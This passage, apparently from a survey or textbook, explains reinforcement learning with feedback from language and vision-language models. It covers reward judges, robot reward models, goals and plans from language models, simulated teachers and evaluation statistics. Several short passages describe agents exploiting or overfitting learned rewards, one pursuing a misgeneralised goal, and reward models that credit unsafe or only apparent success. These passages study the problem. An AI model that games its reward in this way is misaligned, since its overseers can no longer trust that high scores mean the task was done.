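A language model can also judge a whole episode at once. Klissarov and colleagues describe work in which Kwon and colleagues (2023) gave a language model every state and action from an episode and used its verdict at the end as the reward. This removes the need for a separate reward model, but the agent gets only one reward per episode. The method was also impractical for long games such as NetHack, because the record of an episode was too long for the language models of the time.

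With images, the cheapest score is the similarity between the picture and a description of the goal. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns the image into a list of numbers u and the text into a list v. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

With this method, the designer writes a short description, such as "an open drawer", and the agent gets a reward at every step without any labels. It has performed badly in recent tests. In tests by Ni and colleagues, agents trained on CLIP's scores succeeded 4.8% of the time across seven tasks. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents trained with another model, BLIP-2, succeeded 72% of the time at opening a window but averaged 15% over six tasks.

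Ni and colleagues blame the difference between the simulated scenes and the model's training data. The score can mislead an agent even when the model understands the picture. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) that a robot that lets go of an object to get a better grip moves away from the goal picture, so its reward can fall although it is doing the right thing.

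Vision-language models can also give ratings. ERL-VLM collects ratings of single images or clips and fits a reward model to them. With the same judge and about 5,000 labels each, ERL-VLM averaged 37% success on the seven tasks, while RL-VLM-F, which uses comparisons, averaged 57%. Ratings did better on the button-pressing task, where they led to 33% success and comparisons to none. But on every task tested in the RL-VLM-F experiments, comparisons worked better than asking the model for a raw score. Comparisons are the safer choice when a designer can make a few thousand calls to the model.

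### Models trained to judge robots

Researchers have also trained judges on recordings of many robots and tasks. The main difficulty is that most recordings show successful demonstrations, and a judge trained only on successes can't learn to recognise failure.

ReWiND creates examples of failure by playing successful videos backwards. If a video shows a robot putting a cup on a shelf, the reversed version shows the cup leaving the shelf, so the correct progress score goes down. A model could learn to give later frames higher scores whatever they show, so ReWiND gives the model the position of only the first frame. However, reversed videos don't look like real accidents, because they show the gripper carrying the cup back rather than dropping it.

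*RoboReward* (2026) trains a model to grade a robot's finished attempt at a task from 1 to 5. The training data includes successful videos cut short, which teach the model to give partial credit, and videos paired with instructions for a different task, which teach it to check what the robot was supposed to do. Real failures from robot trials add subtler mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter version had the best overall accuracy of 22 models, including much larger general-purpose ones, on a test of real-robot videos with human-checked labels. More accurate grades led to better agents in simulation and on real robots.

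Robometer learns from more than a million recordings on 21 kinds of robot, including failed and clumsy attempts. Its one shared network outputs the progress at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two attempts is better. Another system, Reward-DAgger, uses Robometer during training to decide when the robot should ask a person to intervene.

All these models output a "reward", but their rewards measure different things. Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods into five families by what each method's reward measures. The example in the last column of this table is a robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off.

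| Family | Question | Example of an output | After the cup falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboReward's grade from 1 to 5 | The grade should be low, if the video shows the fall |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | ReWiND's progress score | The score should drop |
| Relative | Which is better? | RL-VLM-F's choice between two images | The earlier image should win |
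| Temporal value | What stage is it at, how long will it take, or what return can the agent expect? | Seconds until completion | The time should rise, but the expected return can stay high if the robot usually recovers |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Robometer's progress, completion and preference | The outputs may disagree |

The designer has to match the judge's output to its use. To pick the best of ten attempts, the judge only has to rank them correctly. Using its score to train an agent is more demanding, because training will push the agent towards behaviour that the judge overrates. A score that estimates expected return also depends on which policy continues the task, so it can become wrong when the agent improves.

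### How often the labels are right

Labels from vision-language models contain many mistakes. Ni and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices with task completion on their ten tasks. Given videos, the model chose correctly for 51.5% of pairs, chose wrongly for 15.0% and gave no preference for 33.5%. With single images, the figures were 41.6%, 15.6% and 42.8%. Among the pairs where it gave a preference, it was right 77% of the time for videos and 73% for images.

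Accuracy depends heavily on how different the two images are. Wu and colleagues took pairs of frames from demonstrations of four tasks and averaged the answers of five vision-language models:

| Frames between the two images | No answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

The high figures apply to easy questions. In a successful demonstration, the later frame shows more progress, so the test contains no near misses or attempts that only look successful, both of which an agent often produces during training.

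The order of the options also affects the answer. Wu and colleagues found that vision-language models tended to favour the second image and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. They reduced both problems by having the model describe each image separately before comparing them. It also helps to ask every question twice, with the order reversed, and treat the answers as a tie if the model picks the option shown second both times. This does not remove other biases, such as Llama 2's tendency to prefer longer messages in NetHack whichever came first, and the reward model can learn that preference as if it were part of the task.

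Language models make some mistakes because they lack a skill that the judgement requires. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on comparing pairs of agents in Darkroom, a 10×10 grid where an agent earns 1 point for every step it spends on the goal square. The prompt explained this rule and gave the goal and the list of squares each agent had visited. Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly, mainly because they couldn't count how often the goal appeared in each list. In one pair, one agent had spent 68 of 100 steps on the goal and the other 71.

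GPT-4.1, which could write and run a short program to do the counting, was right on all 100 pairs. A tool can therefore help a lot when the judge knows the rule but can't apply it reliably. The result is little evidence of how well a model can judge behaviour that is hard to define. In Darkroom, the counting program could also have supplied the reward by itself.

Larger models have usually been better judges. In NetHack, agents' success at reaching the third level rose as the judge grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Katkuri and colleagues got no successful policies in a preliminary test with Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. But SPEAR used a model of the same size and family on its physical robot, and RoboReward's model is no larger, so careful questions or specialised training can make up for a model's smaller size.

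Most of these tests take the simulator's measure of progress as the right answer, so they don't show whether the models agree with people. Liang and colleagues cite one comparison on a real robot, by Tian and colleagues, in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour and to behaviour that only looked like the task, which human evaluators rejected. The contractors in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues got only about 5% to 10% of answers wrong, but game clips may be easier to judge than images of a robot arm.

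### Correcting a goal the agent learned wrongly

A judge can also help when the reward is correct but the agent has learned the wrong goal from it. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays skilful in new situations but pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only during training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) studies a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, so the mouse could learn to run to the corner and ignore the cheese.

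They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed GPT-4 a sample of the mouse's routes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's responses identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, recorded 158 attempts and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of them, described in text. GPT-4 chose the second option in 56% of cases and the first in 43%, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Finally, they resumed training the mouse in its original mazes, using a reward model fitted to GPT-4's preferences.

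During training, the cheese appeared within an area whose size varied between experiments; in tests, it could be anywhere. This agent did better in the tests than one trained on the original reward throughout for seven of the area sizes, and equally well for three others. The smallest areas gave the mouse almost no chance to learn the difference between cheese and corner, while the ordinary agent learned the difference without help when the area was largest. The gain was greatest at size 4, between these extremes.

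A model can give useful feedback on a task it can't do, as GPT-4 did here without being able to solve the mazes itself. But the improved agent also had an advantage that didn't depend on GPT-4's judgment. Its reward model came from mazes with the cheese in new places, and the ordinary agent never benefited from those mazes. If the designer can compute the true reward in such mazes, training the agent there is simpler. The method is meant for cases where that reward isn't available or the training environment can't be changed.

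## Guiding the agent with goals, plans and instructions in words

A judge can only score what the agent has already done. If the agent seldom does anything useful, a person or a language model can instead tell it what to try. The environment's reward still defines the task, and the guidance directs the agent's search for actions that earn that reward.

### Instructions from people

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull before reaching the first reward, a key. An agent trained with A3C, a policy-gradient method, scored 0 after 200 million frames. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) gave the agent a list of instructions, such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope", and a small extra reward for completing each one.

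The program has to recognise when the agent has completed an instruction. Kaplan and colleagues played through the game several times and used image-matching code to label 15,000 frames with the instructions they satisfied. They then trained a network to turn two recent frames into a list of numbers u and a sentence into a list v, so that u · v is positive when the sentence fits the frames. When the product is positive, the agent gets the bonus and moves on to the next instruction, so it can't collect the same bonus repeatedly by staying on the ladder.

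After 10 million frames, the instructed agent scored 500, while the best of seven other methods scored 76. After 60 million, it scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the best agent on a public leaderboard. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only their agent had instructions. Their agent also relied on recordings of people playing the game, which could have served directly as demonstrations. In the later experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, agents that learned from demonstrations and the true score averaged 4,640. The instructions had the advantage of carrying over to new places, as the network recognised completed instructions in the second room even when its training data left that room out.

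A bonus for following instructions can also stop being useful. In the game Breakout, Kaplan and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping the paddle under the ball and penalised it for losing a life. Early in training, this agent scored more than three times as much as an ordinary agent. The ordinary agent later overtook it, partly because the ball eventually moves too fast for the paddle to stay beneath it.

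People can also give instructions while a robot works. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used one policy to issue a command in words every four seconds and another to turn the command into arm movements. A user who sees a mistake says "stop" and gives a different command, such as "move a bit to the left". The program saves the correction and later trains the first policy to give the same command in similar situations. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi include this system in their survey of reinforcement learning, but the robot learns only by imitation. The method resembles HG-DAgger, except that the user intervenes with words instead of physically.

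The robot packed a bag, prepared trail mix and cleaned a plate. Live corrections raised its success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and how much of it the robot had to complete. Training on the corrections raised the robot's success rate without help by 15 to 45 points. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Success was far from perfect even with live corrections, so Shi and colleagues conclude that further gains have to come from the policy that controls the arms.

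### Instructions and descriptions

An instruction tells the agent which action to take, whereas a description tells it something about the reward. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in a game about picking mushrooms. The game has nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures, and each patch contains three of them. Each colour and texture adds a fixed amount to a mushroom's value. "Take the spotted red one" is an instruction, and "Blue is worth −2" is a description.

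The better message depends on H, the number of patches the listener will visit. Its value to the listener is

$$U=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)U_{\text{later}}$$

Here U_now is the expected reward in the current patch, and U_later is the average over possible future patches. With H = 1, only the current patch matters. With H = 4, future patches have three quarters of the weight.

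An instruction can pick out the best mushroom in the current patch, but that kind of mushroom appears in only a third of all possible patches. In the rest, a listener who takes the instruction literally has to choose at random. A description that gives the value of the color blue helps in 75% of patches, those that contain both blue mushrooms and mushrooms of other colors. Instructions therefore work better than descriptions under close supervision, but worse when the agent will face many new situations alone.

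Sumers and colleagues asked 99 people to choose messages from a menu to help imaginary tourists pick mushrooms. People mostly chose instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four. The researchers then gave these messages to a program that learned the mushrooms' values by trial and error. Without a message, the program scored 12.1 points less over 25 choices than it would have by always choosing the best mushroom. The gap was 10.2 points when it took the message literally, and 9.6 when it also inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking. That program generalises less from an instruction, because an instruction suggests that the speaker had the current patch in mind.

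Each choice in this game is independent of the others, so the agent never has to plan. In the key-and-door world, a description such as "the green square is worth 1" would be true but wouldn't help much, because the agent struggles to reach the square. The instruction "Pick up the key" would help much more, even though the agent will face many new grids.

### Goals from a language model

People have to write new instructions for each game. ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models) instead asks a language model what would be sensible to try. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, first trained agents on these suggestions alone, without the environment's reward. At each step:

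1. A captioning program describes what the agent sees.
2. A language model receives the description and a list of available actions, and suggests several goals, such as "chop tree".
3. The program removes goals that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and the captioning program describes what it did.
5. A smaller language model turns this description c and each goal gᵢ into lists of numbers. The program scores how well they match by their cosine, as with CLIP.

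If the best match exceeds a threshold T, it becomes the reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}\max_i \cos(c,g_i) & \text{if this exceeds } T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the goals are "chop tree" and "drink water", T is 0.9, and the agent chops a tree. If the action's similarities to the two goals are 0.98 and 0.3, the reward is 0.98. Chopping trees then earns no reward for the rest of the episode. Motif rewards messages that a language model prefers in pairwise comparisons, whereas ELLM depends on the model naming a goal in advance.

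In Crafter, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents rewarded for a hand-written list of sensible goals unlocked about nine. These results come from a modified version of the game. Du and colleagues had made it easier and replaced its all-purpose "do" action with specific ones, including useless actions such as "eat zombie". The useless actions gave the language model more to rule out by common sense.

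About a third of the suggested goals were bad:

| Goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as chopping a tree when none is in view | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Contrary to common sense, such as drinking a tree | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter, such as building a house | 5.0% | 0% |

Impossible goals did little harm because the agent never received a reward for them. Senseless goals made up almost a third of the rewarded goals, so the agent spent some of its training learning pointless behaviour. A missing goal can do more lasting damage. The language model's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone.

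Du and colleagues then used the pretrained policies to help new agents learn seven specific tasks. Each new agent took half of its exploratory actions from a pretrained policy instead of choosing them at random. This worked better than continuing to train the pretrained policy, which did poorly. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks.

The same approach helped in Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would expect them. The language model answered yes or no to each pairing of an object and a place, and the program stored the answers for reuse. The model correctly rejected 88% to 94% of wrong pairings in four rooms but accepted only 50% to 88% of correct ones, so in the worst room the agent got no reward for half of the correct pairings. Some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room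 table. ELLM had higher success rates than the other exploration methods in three of the four rooms, with the largest gains in the two rooms where the language model was most accurate.

ELLM depends on accurate captions, which a simulator can generate from its internal data. Du and colleagues also tried a captioning network trained on about 1,700 labels, roughly half of them from people. Its captions often described achievements that hadn't happened. ELLM performed worse with these captions, but still fairly well. The method is less useful for fine movements that are hard to put into words.

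### Plans and suggested actions

A language model can also directly choose the next subgoal for a lower-level policy to carry out. SayCan, a 2022 robot system described in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), combines the model's suggestions with value estimates for skills the robot already has. Suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "go to the sink" 0.4, but the robot's chances of completing them from its current position are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06 and 0.36, so the robot goes to the sink first.

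*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* considers it too expensive to involve a language model directly in retraining on complex tasks. One way to avoid most calls to the model is to have it write its advice as a program. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) does this with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a task called Unlock, the program opens the door if it is directly ahead, picks up the key if it is visible, heads for the door once it has the key, and otherwise explores. The researchers run each program and describe any failures to the model, which revises the program. The agent can consult the finished program at every step with almost no extra computation, but any remaining mistake will recur in every episode.

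The agent therefore needs a way to outgrow bad advice. A simple one is to mix the two sets of action probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=w_k\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s)+(1-w_k)\,\pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)$$

Here π_θ is the agent's own policy, and w_k is the weight on the advice in episode k. Suppose the agent faces the key, but the language model thinks "toggle" picks it up and gives the correct action a probability of only 0.05. The agent's own policy starts with one chance in seven and improves with experience. This table compares a constant weight of 0.8 with one that starts at 0.8 and halves every 1,000 episodes, assuming for simplicity that the agent's own policy improves equally fast in both cases:

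| Episode | Agent's own chance of "pick up" | Constant weight | Decaying weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 14% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 23% | 86% |

If the model had given "pick up" a probability of 0.9, the agent would have chosen it 75% of the time from the start. The bad advice slows the agent down at first but has little effect later. The agent can recover only if it sometimes tries the right action, so the weight should start below 1 unless the model gives every action some chance. The learning algorithm also has to handle actions that the agent's own policy didn't choose, as methods with a replay buffer can.

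Another approach is to penalise the agent for departing from the language model's policy, as *How Can LLM Guide RL?* (2024) does. For a single decision, the usual form of this penalty leads to

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto \pi_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where Q is the action's estimated value and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two actions, and the model gives the better one a probability of 0.1 although it is worth 1 more. The agent chooses it 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.2. The algorithm in *How Can LLM Guide RL?* needs much less experience when the model's policy is close to the best one, and can still find the best policy when it isn't.

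The weight can also drop to zero all at once. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a language model guided an agent through the first 64 episodes of a cybersecurity task. The agent did better during those episodes when it sampled from the model's probabilities than when it always took the model's top choice. After the guidance stopped, its average reward was about 68 if it had sampled and 59 if it had taken the top choice. An unaided agent caught up at about episode 4,800, so the guidance saved thousands of episodes but didn't raise the final performance.

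### Learning when to ask

An agent can also learn when to ask a language model for advice. In *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (2023), a small policy decides whether to continue with the current plan or ask for a new one, and training discourages unnecessary questions. For example, if success earns a reward of 1 and each question carries a penalty of 0.01, asking is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

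In *LaGR-SEQ*, Karimpanal, Semage and colleagues (2023) measured the savings on tasks that involve completing a pattern, such as stacking eight cubes in order of size. When the main agent earns a reward, a second agent decides whether to ask a language model to complete the pattern. In the stacking task, the second agent earns 1 if the model's answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 for not asking. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the average reward for asking is 2p − 1, so the second agent learns to ask when p is above one half. Once the model gives a correct answer, the main agent follows it.

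| Task | Language model | Calls without learned asking | Calls with learned asking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | GPT-3 | 284 | 126 | 56% |
| Completing an image | GPT-3 | 390 | 236 | 39% |
| Completing an image | GPT-4 | 92 | 60 | 36% |

The main agent learned equally well with fewer calls. The savings were smaller on images, perhaps partly because the second agent received a reward of 0 both for a wrong answer and for not asking.

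The method needs a function that can check the model's answers. In the stacking task, this function counted how many cubes were in the right position, so the designer had already put the solution into the code. Karimpanal and colleagues also limit the method to common, meaningful patterns, because a language model can't guess an arbitrary one.

An agent can also ask people questions. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains an agent to ask clarifying questions, using reinforcement learning with rewards from a language model. The agent can ask only certain kinds of question, because it would be difficult for a language model to answer and grade open-ended ones over tens of millions of steps.

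### A trained agent or the language model alone

If a language model knows what to do next, it could also play the game itself. Two papers from 2025 allow a comparison in Crafter, where human experts score 50.5%:

| System | What chooses the actions | Crafter score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-4 | 8.3 ± 1.2 | *Causal-aware Large Language Models* |
| Reflexion | GPT-4 | 11.7 ± 1.4 | *Causal-aware Large Language Models* |
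| SPRING | GPT-4 | 27.3 ± 1.2 | *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning* |
| AdaRefiner, 1 million steps | Trained agent with guidance | 14.3 ± 1.6 | *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning* |
| AdaRefiner, 5 million steps | Trained agent with guidance | 26.8 ± 1.7 | *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning* |
| Causal-aware LLMs, 5 million steps | Trained agent with guidance | 27.7 ± 1.4 | *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning* |

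In *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025), the trained agents clearly beat GPT-4 with the simpler prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion. But *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes SPRING in its comparison, which also gives GPT-4 the text of the paper that introduced Crafter. SPRING did about as well as the best two trained agents, without their 5 million steps of practice. The trained agents got their guidance from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller language model. Training therefore allowed a small model to match a large one, but not to score higher.

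Those results probably understate what a language model can now do alone, because GPT-4 dates from 2023. For example, the policies that Codex wrote from source code were competitive with conventional reinforcement learning in the tests by Zhang, Cui and colleagues. If a game's code is readable, a designer should try having a language model write the policy before training a guided agent. The distinction between a language model that acts alone and one that guides an agent is also becoming less clear. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) makes a language model the player in Crafter and trains it to decide when to write a plan.

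Training still makes sense when an agent can practise quickly and calls to a language model are expensive. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of Crafter that runs 250 times as fast as the original, which makes runs of over a billion steps practical. ELLM agents trained without seeing the suggested goals can also play without the language model afterwards, whereas an agent that follows plans needs something to keep supplying them.

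A trained policy matters more for robots. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to issue commands to a robot. Its mistakes included commands to lower a gripper that was already touching the table and to release a sponge that was still mostly outside the bag. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but speed is also a problem. The robot's recordings contain 50 joint positions per second, so a command every four seconds covers about 200 positions. If a model takes seconds to respond, a faster policy has to control those movements.

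## Measuring whether the feedback helped

To show that feedback helped, an experiment has to compare the agent with agents trained without it. An agent that solves a task after 700 human comparisons might also have solved it with no feedback, with a simple bonus for exploring, or on a second attempt.

### What to compare with

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No feedback, same training time | The agent would have learned the task anyway |
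| Ground-truth reward | The task is too hard for the learning algorithm, whatever the feedback |
| Hand-written reward | A few lines of code would have worked as well |
| Generic exploration bonus | Any encouragement to explore would have worked as well |
| Same budget spent on retries | The gain came from having more attempts and keeping the best |
| Zero or random reward | The gain came from the data or the algorithm, not from the feedback |

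Feedback methods need to be compared at equal training time because gains from extra training can be mistaken for gains from better feedback. In the MiniGrid experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents trained on a single generated reward function succeeded at KeyCorridor 31.2% of the time after 3,000 episodes and 54.8% after 4,500. Results on this task vary a lot between runs, but if a feedback method had been trained for 1,500 extra episodes, much of that difference could have been wrongly attributed to the feedback.

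Retries are also a hard baseline to beat. On UnlockPickup, generating three reward functions and keeping the best one gave a success rate of 24.3%, the same as repeatedly diagnosing and revising one function.

Baselines need as much tuning as the new method, including the weight given to an exploration bonus. A common bonus is *random network distillation* (RND). One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first one's output for the states the agent visits. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as a novelty bonus. On the 5×5 key-and-door grid, bonus weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 led to success rates of 100%, 14.8% and 4.5%, respectively. A researcher who tried only the middle weight would have concluded that a generated reward function, at 85.3%, was far better than an exploration bonus.

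The last comparison matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) found that agents still performed well on many benchmark datasets when every reward was zero or had the wrong sign. Offline algorithms discourage actions that the recordings don't cover, so the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour. If that behaviour is good, almost any feedback will seem to work.

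### Teachers simulated by a program

Asking people to judge every version of every algorithm would take too long, so most experiments use a simulated teacher, a program that answers instantly. Its answers come from a known reward, so researchers can measure how well the trained agent does on that same reward. However, a teacher that never errs is unrealistic, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with simulated teachers that err in different ways.

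Given two clips of H steps, a B-Pref teacher works through these steps:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with the first clip's probability given by the formula below.
4. It flips its answer with probability ε.

$$P=\frac{e^{\beta S_1}}{e^{\beta S_1}+e^{\beta S_2}},\qquad S_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_{i,t}$$

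Here r with subscripts i and t is the reward at step t of clip i. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a discount that runs backwards, so the end of the clip counts most. Each teacher differs from the perfect one in a single setting:

| Teacher | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β very large, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Errs 38% of the time if the totals differ by 0.5, and 0.7% if they differ by 5 |
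| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Errs 10% of the time, however obvious the answer |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Prefers 0.1 on the last of 25 steps to 1 on the first, which counts as only 0.08 |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | Refuses to compare two failures |
| Tie-calling | Tie threshold above 0 | Gives two similar clips half a vote each |

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, a PPO version of the 2017 comparison method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. On the walking tasks, they divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. On the arm tasks, they used success rates.

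Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, including with teachers that skipped questions or called ties. Both often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, and the errors are not reported to have reversed the ranking. On Quadruped, the harder walking task, teachers that skipped questions or called ties even led to better results than a perfect teacher. A perfect teacher picks a winner however small the difference, which may train the reward model to score equally good clips differently.

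Later work suggests that labeling errors can change how large a method's advantage appears. The method in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) had its largest advantage when labels were few or noisy, so a test with a perfect teacher would understate it. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses B-Pref's noise, at two levels that change 16% and 28% of the labels. These errors are mostly random, but people also make systematic ones.

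### The same experiments with people

People often give different answers from simulated teachers, which are programs that give feedback in place of a person. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports high disagreement between the two on all its tasks and warns that tests with simulated teachers can mislead.

The largest comparison is in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). About 100 paid crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning compared clips from existing recordings. The researchers then trained offline agents on the workers' answers, on a program's answers and on the task's own reward. The table shows some of the results. IQL and TD3BC are offline learning algorithms. Locomotion scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

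| Task | Algorithm and reward model | Task's own reward | Program's answers | People's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | IQL, simple network | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Nine locomotion datasets | TD3BC, simple network | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Nine locomotion datasets | TD3BC, transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Breakout | CQL, image network | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Q*bert | CQL, image network | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
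| Three driving tasks | IQL | 70% success | 63% | 71% |

With IQL, people's answers were on average about as useful as the program's. With TD3BC, the simple network was the better reward model for the program's answers, but the transformer, which takes the history of the clip into account, was much better for people's. A researcher who tested only with a program would therefore have chosen the worse reward model for people's answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer is better at picking out the key events that people respond to.

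These averages come from only three runs per task. Because the agents learned offline, a comparison with zero reward would also be needed to show how much of each score came from the answers. The quality of the crowd's work also depended on preparation. On a left-turn driving task, workers agreed with experts 98% of the time after the researchers showed them five worked examples and filtered out labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. Such filtering removes careless answers but can also remove sincere disagreement with the experts.

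In a smaller study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that agents trained on ratings from people did nearly as well as those trained on simulated ratings, although the eight participants often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns. But *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one of the methods it tested did much worse with a program's answers than with people's, while two others did about equally well with both. A simulated teacher is useful for finding methods that do badly when the feedback contains errors, but the final choice between methods needs at least a small test with people.

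### Counting the costs

Feedback methods use steps in the environment, people's time, calls to a language model and full training runs. A method can save one of these by using more of another. For example, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only ten labelled comparisons per task, but it uses a large video model to label 10,000 to 50,000 more pairs and starts from an existing set of recordings.

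Suppose two methods produce equally good agents. The first asks a person 700 questions at five seconds each and trains one agent. The second has a language model write 80 reward functions for a total of $1 and trains an agent on each. With a person's time at $30 an hour, the totals depend on the price of a training run:

| | Human comparisons | Generated reward code |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 58 minutes, $29 | None |
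| Model calls | None | $1 |
| Training runs | 1 | 80 |
| Total at $0.10 per run (fast simulator) | $29 | $9 |
| Total at $50 per run (physical robot) | $79 | $4,001 |

The second method is cheaper only if a run costs less than about 36 cents. Even in the fast simulator, it would cost more than the first if someone had to spend an hour writing the success test that chooses among the 80 functions.

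A graph of training progress can leave out some of the work that went into the feedback. Wang and colleagues show that agents reached 80% success on the key-and-door grids in fewer episodes with refined reward functions than with hand-written ones. As they point out, that count excludes the trial runs used to refine the functions, which can add up to 1,500 episodes. Failed model calls should also be counted. In their tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 80 usable reward functions and 29 attempts that the program rejected.

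### Few runs and uncertain averages

Two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently, yet researchers often report only three to ten runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured the effect of using so few in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) by running five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Researchers usually compared algorithms by their median score across games. With that measure, they needed about 25 runs to reliably detect that one algorithm was 25% better than another, and about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

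They recommend the *interquartile mean* instead. It pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Take eight scores:

0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 5.0

The mean is 1.0, which only one run reached. The median and the interquartile mean are both 0.5. If the 0.4 run had scored 0, the median would stay at 0.5, but the interquartile mean would fall to 0.43. The interquartile mean therefore uses more of the data than the median, but one extreme score can't dominate it. It also needs fewer runs to detect an improvement.

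To show the uncertainty, a program can draw a new set of runs for each task from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recompute the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives a 95% confidence interval. This works well with ten runs per task, but with three the interval is too narrow.

The interquartile mean can hide failures in feedback methods. If one run in five learns to exploit the reward, those runs fall in the discarded quarter and barely affect the result, although the designer may most need to know about them. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which keeps such failures visible.

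Another useful figure is the probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other on the same task. If method A scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and method B scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, A wins six of the nine possible pairings, or 67%. The team applied this measure to published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 games, and found that several claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%.

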